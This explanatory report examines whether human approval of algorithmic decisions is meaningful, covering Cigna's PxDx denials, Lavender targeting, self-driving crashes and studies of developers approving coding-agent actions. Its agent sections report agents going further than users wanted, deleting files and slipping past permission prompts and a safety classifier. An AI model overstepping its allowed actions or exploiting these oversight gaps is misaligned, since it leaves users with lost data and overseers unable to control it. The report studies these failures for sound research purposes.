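The medical director who denied 121,000 claims would have needed about 40 hours at the average pace, 4,000 hours at two minutes per claim, and 20,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. One person could not have worked the longer hours, even if told to review more carefully. The deployer effectively set the amount of checking when it decided how many claims to send to each doctor, regardless of any fatigue from approving so many denials.

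Whether an insurer can afford proper review depends on how much each denial saves. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Assuming for illustration that a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review would cost $5 and a ten-minute review $25, so either would preserve most of the saving. But former executives put the cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars, which would eliminate the saving. Cigna could therefore probably have afforded a short review of each file, though perhaps not the full procedure with a nurse and a medical director.

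### The lawsuit over the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was necessary, but the patients alleged that PxDx had decided instead. Cigna replied that its doctors made the decisions, since each denial needed their approval.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected this defence in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He found that the plain language of the plan contradicted Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same conclusion about a California law that allows only a competent, licensed professional to deny a request on medical grounds. If doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they could not even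 oversee the algorithm.

At that stage of a case, the court has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish how long the doctors took. Drozd also ruled partly in Cigna's favour, dismissing the claim for unpaid benefits and finding that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The main remaining claim is that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms. A claim under California's law on unfair business practices also remains.

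The case is still far from a verdict. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient in August, leaving two. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed the same month, proposed that the patients ask by 29 October to represent everyone in their position and that both sides file their remaining motions by May 2027. The earlier schedule set the trial for November 2027. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. Much better evidence about the reviews may therefore emerge.

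### What the reviewing clinician must now do

The California Legislature responded to the wider use of such tools with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024). State law already reserved medical denials for licensed professionals. The new provisions add that an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. This makes Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" largely irrelevant in future cases. The professional must review and consider what the patient's doctor recommended, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

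The law covers reviews after treatment, so it can apply to a process like PxDx. A doctor who saw only codes and a coverage policy would have trouble showing they had considered the patient's circumstances, although an insurer might argue that the patient's medical history wasn't "applicable" to a simple test. The law sets maximum times for decisions, such as 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for a review. It also requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically, which could reveal errors that individual doctors miss.

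Arizona's rule is shorter and in one respect stricter. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This seems to rule out signing 50 denials at once, but a doctor could still click through them one by one, since Arizona sets no minimum review time either.

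Other states' laws differ in wording and scope. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires clinicians to consider much the same information as California's law does, but only for prior authorisation, so it wouldn't apply to PxDx. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that Indiana now requires a professional to review the patient's medical record before an insurer relies on AI to downgrade a claim to a cheaper code. From January 2027, Utah will require clinicians to use medical judgment that AI recommendations do not dictate. Nebraska, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), prohibits insurers from using AI output as the sole basis for finding care unnecessary. This "sole basis" rule has the same loophole as the word "solely" in the GDPR. An auditor has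 more to check when a rule lists what the doctor must read.

These state laws may not last. KFF Health News reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that seeks to override most state regulation of AI.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the main account of the Israeli military's Lavender system in April 2024. The account is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and spoke anonymously. The Guardian published a parallel story based on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. Readers cannot check who the officers were or how much of the operation they saw.

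According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members, and could raise a score if, for example, someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

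The officers said the military approved the use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, officers often checked only that the person named was a man, for instance by listening to a recording of his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

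A check of this kind can catch only one sort of error, a woman marked by mistake. It would miss the other errors the officers described, such as a man who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants, and the check would have approved nearly every man among them as a target. The 10% is uncertain because it comes from the military's own sample, as the anonymous officers described it, and depends on whom the military counted as a member.

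After the 20-second approval, people still had to locate the target, estimate how many civilians would die and choose a weapon. Not everyone on the list was attacked. But these later steps did not include rechecking whether the man was a militant, and he could not appeal a mistake as an insured patient can appeal a wrongful denial. A mistake could also kill his family, since the military, according to the officers, often bombed suspects at home.

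The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own restrictions.

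If this is right, the analyst was an advised decision-maker, whereas the officers described a gatekeeper with almost no information. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directives describe what analysts should do and the officers described what they did under pressure. Accounts from six people can't establish how common the 20-second check was, but they are better evidence of practice than a directive.

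### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each target. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can mean different things for different weapons and situations. People may exercise that judgment when they decide how, when and where to use a weapon, without commanding each shot. Such a weapon could have a person on the loop, or nobody watching after launch.

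The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees when it does. The directive is also limited to weapons. A program that recommends names to an officer, who then orders an ordinary air strike, is not an autonomous weapon, however little the officer checks. The phrase would therefore be of limited help with a system like Lavender, where a human had to order the strike and the doubtful judgment was made before that order.

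### What an empty approval still does

An approval can change the legal status of an algorithm's output even when the person approving it checks nothing. A computer finds the mismatch between two codes, but once a medical director signs the letter, the insurer can present the denial as the doctor's decision that state law and the health plan require. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that colleagues had thought the process might be in a "legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers had approved it. PxDx ran for more than ten years before a judge considered whether the signature was enough. Drozd's order suggests that it may not be, and a similar approval in Europe would probably fail the tests of meaningful involvement there.

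The person who approves a decision can also be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes failures in which the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the public account focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the confusing control room.

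A frequent example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was a person on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

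Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and in 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, for which she received three years' probation. The outcome only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez could have braked, but she had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. One can blame Vasquez in part and still think that Uber had given her a job at which people predictably fail.

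### When the organisation is held liable

Other cases show that an operator doesn't always take the blame. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber over its deactivated drivers, and the employees in its risk team were not on trial. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal. The defendants in the Cigna case are also the companies, although no court has yet found them liable. The doctors who signed the denials are not defendants, but ProPublica published some of their names.

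A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert, reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a young woman. In 2025, a Miami jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. The driver was in much the same position as Vasquez, but here the jury also considered how Tesla had designed and promoted the system.

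The difference seems to come partly from the kind of law involved. A criminal charge usually requires a careless or deliberate act by a particular person, and the operator's act is the easiest to find. Civil courts and data protection authorities can instead ask whether an organisation kept its promises, designed a safe product or followed the rules on personal data. These few well-known cases can't show how often operators take the blame, and they leave out internal discipline, which rarely becomes public.

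Rules meant to make review more accountable can also expose the individual reviewer to more blame. In California, a written denial to a doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. This helps a doctor who wants to argue for a patient, and a reviewer who expects such a call has a reason to read the file. But the reviewer can read it only if the insurer allows enough time, and the letter doesn't name whoever set the reviewer's quota of claims.

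## Developers who approve the actions of AI agents

A catch rate has been published for people who approve the actions of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out software tasks. None has been published for Cigna's doctors or the Israeli officers. The people who approve an agent's actions are purely gatekeepers, because the agent proposes one exact action and they can only allow or refuse it.

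When a user tells a coding agent to fix a bug, for example, the language model chooses a first step, such as reading a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the step and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. A session can take hundreds of steps. The agent usually has the same access to the computer as its user, so a mistaken command can delete documents that have no backup.

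### When the agent stops

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most widely used coding agents. In its manual mode, according to Anthropic, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network. Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, go ahead without a prompt. In an example that Anthropic gives, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can choose from up to four answers:

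- yes, which allows the action once;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind, which saves a rule for future sessions on the same project;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user;
- no, with an optional comment telling the agent what to do instead.

Users can also write their own rules, or start a session in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated machines where the agent can't cause damage. Codex, a rival agent, offers similar choices. In one common setting, according to OpenAI, it works freely within a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside it.

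By June 2026 many developers had stopped approving some or all of their agents' actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These developers may still read the finished code, but they are no longer gatekeepers for the actions that produce it.

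### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how well people review the prompts they do see. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

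Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

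Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, in which people who approve prompts repeatedly stop paying close attention. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

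With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubts concern who ran the study and how closely it resembles real work. Anthropic ran it, and the company sells Claude Code and has an interest in customers accepting longer sessions with fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command deleted it, and they knew less than its owner would about which commands were normal. Developers at work might therefore do better. But they might also do worse, because people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a harmful command in real life may look much less alarming than the ones in the study.

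The dangerous command also appeared only once per session, which made it easier to miss, just as rare cancers are easier to miss in screening. This is fairly realistic, because a useful agent rarely proposes something disastrous. A reviewer who saw dangerous commands more often might catch a larger share. But even if developers at work caught three times as many as the testers did, they would miss most of them.

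In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through them by reflex, but an approval rate is much weaker evidence than the experiment. In one Codex mode, a separate reviewer agent decides in place of the user, and OpenAI says it approves around 99% of requests.

### Commands, plans and finished changes

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent investigates a task, writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. The difference suggests that people are willing to disagree with an agent when it gives them something worth reading.

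A plan is also easier to judge than a command, because the developer can compare it with what they wanted, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it will do to the computer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern in their reasons for stepping in. The most common reason, mentioned by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

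The 39% doesn't measure how often developers catch bad plans, because many rejections are probably ordinary revisions. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code means choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change. People who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or be more careful than those who don't. Even with a good plan, an agent can run the wrong commands, such as deleting the wrong folder when the plan was to remove old files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

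Developers who read every command can still approve a harmful one, because the prompt may not contain the information that matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to such harm. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. Prompts showed commands but not their effects on files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

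A developer could open the script before approving it, but hardly anyone would do that dozens of times a day. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners were in a better position to judge because they had independent information at hand. The file-damage reports can't show how often approval prompts fail, because people mostly write publicly about an agent when something has gone badly wrong, and seldom when they refused a bad command in time.

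Developers could also review finished changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen what they do to the files. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected "diffs", which list exactly what changed, were less likely to let through four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands. This may be because careful people both inspect diffs and are stricter about such actions. Nobody has repeated Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous plan or a harmful set of changes, so it isn't known whether people would catch more by reviewing those.

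### What developers report

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

If about half of developers really read each request carefully, one would expect far more than 13.6% of Anthropic's testers to have stopped a clearly dangerous command, although the testers were different people doing different work. Some survey respondents probably overestimated their own care. Others may have read every word without recognising a danger, especially if prompts don't explain what a command does.

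Most developers also said they checked some requests more closely than others, 76.6% when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Checking selectively is reasonable, but it only works if dangerous requests look unusual.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain this difference. Even a thorough code review afterwards may not reveal the harm an action did, because an action such as deleting a file elsewhere on the computer can leave no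 trace in the code.

The 61% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. The most common kind was access to the internet or other outside tools, which is frequently harmless. But 21% of all respondents said they often let the agent read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely.

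Developers who knew about the risks tended to approve actions less carefully. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They don't interpret it as cause and effect, and it seems unlikely that hearing about accidents makes people careless. Developers who give agents more freedom may come across more problems. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a warning alone will improve review.

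Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. They still point to a practical problem with the "don't ask again" button. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a settled preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore create a permanent rule from approvals that a developer gave only because they were tired or rushed.

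### Rules that people write themselves

If people review badly when a prompt interrupts them, they might decide better in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

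One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and left the other 10 for the participant to decide. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | Model filtered first | Wrote own rules |
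|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules stopped fewer excessive actions than those asked to approve each action. The adjusted difference was about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rule writers and the group with a model was less certain. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

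The rules helped so little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the prompt appeared. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. Even for private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked nothing they needed that day, but they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so their choice was understandable.

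It isn't clear why they then approved so much more than the other groups. People who chose "never" had already removed some of the actions they would have refused, which raises the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the whole difference, because excessive actions ran more often overall. Perhaps having written rules made people feel protected and therefore less careful, but Yan's experiment can't test that.

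The group that approved each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, stopping about 60% of excessive actions while refusing only about 6% of necessary ones. Its job was easier because bad actions were common, there were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. Some of its approvals of excessive actions were also hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. The comparison suggests that people can be useful gatekeepers when prompts are few and understandable, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which condition mattered.

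### From human approval to a classifier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Users can still switch to manual mode.

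When a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the developer, the developer moves from being in the loop to being on it, because work continues unless the developer interrupts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts prompting the user again. OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex in which, it says, a separate agent grades requests to go beyond the sandbox. Sessions in that mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often, but the user is still Codex's default reviewer.

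Anthropic also supported the change with data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

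The classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive developer should be better at avoiding this kind of error, because they know what they meant.

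Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers are using) themselves, and warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". This advice is consistent with its finding that people review badly, because a developer who stops to examine one important change faces a very different task from one who is answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

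A classifier could greatly change the mix of cases that a person reviews. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. In manual mode, only one prompt in a thousand would be for a dangerous action. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones, as Anthropic's did in an earlier test, would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. Nearly one in five of the actions left for a person to review would then be dangerous. This should help if people miss dangerous actions because of rarity and fatigue, but it may not. In Yan's experiment, the group with a model as a filter had fewer prompts but didn't stop more excessive actions. The person would also never see the one dangerous action that the classifier let through.

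### Does using agents wear down the reviewer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem is more fundamental than tedious prompts, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to get their own work done while following a fast stream of plans, commands and results. They cope by taking shortcuts, and their skills fade. Bainbridge predicted the same loss of skill in plant operators, though they were not also the customers of the systems they ran.

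Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more output of that kind, which makes careful review harder still. This can happen even if the AI company doesn't intend it.

Anthropic's experiment directly supports the claim that people miss dangerous actions, but it gives only some support to the claim that they miss more as a session goes on. Many developers in the surveys found supervision tiring. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, although 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

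A break might reverse a decline within one session, however, so such a decline doesn't show a loss of skill. For lasting effects, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation, early studies of people writing with chatbots, and users' own accounts. In medicine, one study points to a loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The closest evidence for programming is a 2026 study, cited by Salerno and colleagues, in which students with coding agents did better on their first task but understood the code less well. Because those students were still learning, the study doesn't show that experienced developers forget what they know. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that hasn't been tested directly.

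There is also some evidence that experience changes how people supervise agents without making them passive. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users used automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of reading every request. The records don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

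Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences give good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and test at intervals how many bad actions they catch, both when they are fresh and at the end of a long session.

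## Proposals for making human review effective

When Anthropic found that people rarely stopped dangerous commands, it had a classifier handle most approvals. Organisations that want to or must keep a person in the loop have to improve that person's review instead. Researchers and regulators have proposed many ways to do this, and experiments have tested some of them. How much they can achieve depends partly on whether the person is better at the task than the system.

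### When a person adds anything

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

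| People with AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An employer that only compares staff performance before and after they get an AI could count this as a success without noticing that the AI would have done better by itself.

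One experiment in the meta-analysis shows why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged about 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI. With birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was wrong in 27% of cases, the earlier formula implies that to improve on the AI's accuracy, people had to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its correct ones. They did this with birds but not with reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiment supports Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to check a system that outperforms them.

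These averages come from tasks that researchers chose to study, and they exclude any benefit the researchers didn't measure. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are better evidence about people who decide with an AI's advice than about gatekeepers.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all involving generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, but it is striking that the pattern has survived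 such a large change in the technology.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Adding a person to an algorithmic process may not combine the strengths of both, because each affects how the other works. The person may bring bias into a consistent process, and the system's speed may leave the person no time to consider the circumstances that justified having a person there. Policymakers often assume instead that the two will make up for each other's weaknesses, since an algorithm is consistent but rigid and a person is flexible but inconsistent. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

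Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole human-machine system, including its design and the organisation around it, citing railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly proposes several layers of oversight. Operators correct single outputs, developers monitor overall results and retrain the system when needed, and compliance officers enforce the rules. Developers could detect a gap in rejection rates between men and women that no recruiter would see in individual files.

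*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows how adding a person can make a system more popular but less accurate. The study asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict American students' results in a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

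People who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust the estimate chose it 7 percentage points more often. People who could make adjustments also felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors.

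That last result makes sense because participants had no way to recognise a large error. They saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned how the students had done. A student who does far better than the profile suggests still has an ordinary-looking profile. Child-welfare screeners, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low because they had other records to check.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

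Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Power to intervene.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
- **Access to information.** The person knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible responses to choose a good one.
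- **Freedom to act.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so an employer that gives reviewers a few seconds per case can't fairly blame them for what they miss.

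Reviewers' intentions also depend on their employer. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff approved notices without proper review. Reviewers can also undermine a good policy. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) used a standard dataset to show that a person who may change only a limited number of recommendations can still shift the overall results substantially. If that person's values differ from the agency's, the results may move away from the agency's goals.

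The four conditions are more useful for explaining why a review failed than for predicting that one will work. Most of the difficulty lies in the second, that the reviewer knows "enough". The bail judges had authority over the decision and a detailed report, but most still made worse decisions than the algorithm. Finding out whether a reviewer knows enough requires checking whether they catch errors.

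EDPS's 2025 report recommends measures to help employers meet the conditions for effective review. It says employers should give reviewers secure jobs, enough time and clear instructions, and make sure nobody fears punishment for overriding the system. When something goes wrong, they should investigate the whole system before blaming the operator. Auditors should check how heavily staff rely on the output, and where reliance is heavy, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. These measures are sensible, but EDPS doesn't estimate how many more errors reviewers would catch with them. The evidence is better for some of the specific remedies below.

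### Explanations

Showing reviewers the reasons for an output might help them notice when those reasons are bad. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The clinicians saw each patient without advice, either at the start or later, and received a recommendation in 12 other scenarios. A third of the recommendations were wrong, and some came with an explanation.

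| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation (all versions) | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, with experts' rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a short list of facts about the patient. This was the only version of the wrong advice that left them scoring significantly lower than they did with no advice. The study shows that the explanations didn't protect clinicians from bad advice. People often cite it as evidence that simple explanations mislead, but the difference between scores for wrong advice with the list and without it (0.262 against 0.298) could easily be chance. Correct advice hardly helped clinicians. Someone who followed every recommendation would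 have scored 0.667, while clinicians who received recommendations averaged 0.356.

Other evidence is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, AI improved people's performance more when it came with explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% and did not measurably reduce correct overrides. The gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points, and its confidence interval just reached zero effect.

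An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can verify it. "Refused because of three missed payments" is useful to a loan officer who can look up the payments. If the officer can't look them up, the explanation may only make the refusal sound more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the best form of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how much people trust the AI and whether they recover from its errors.

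### Judging first, and training

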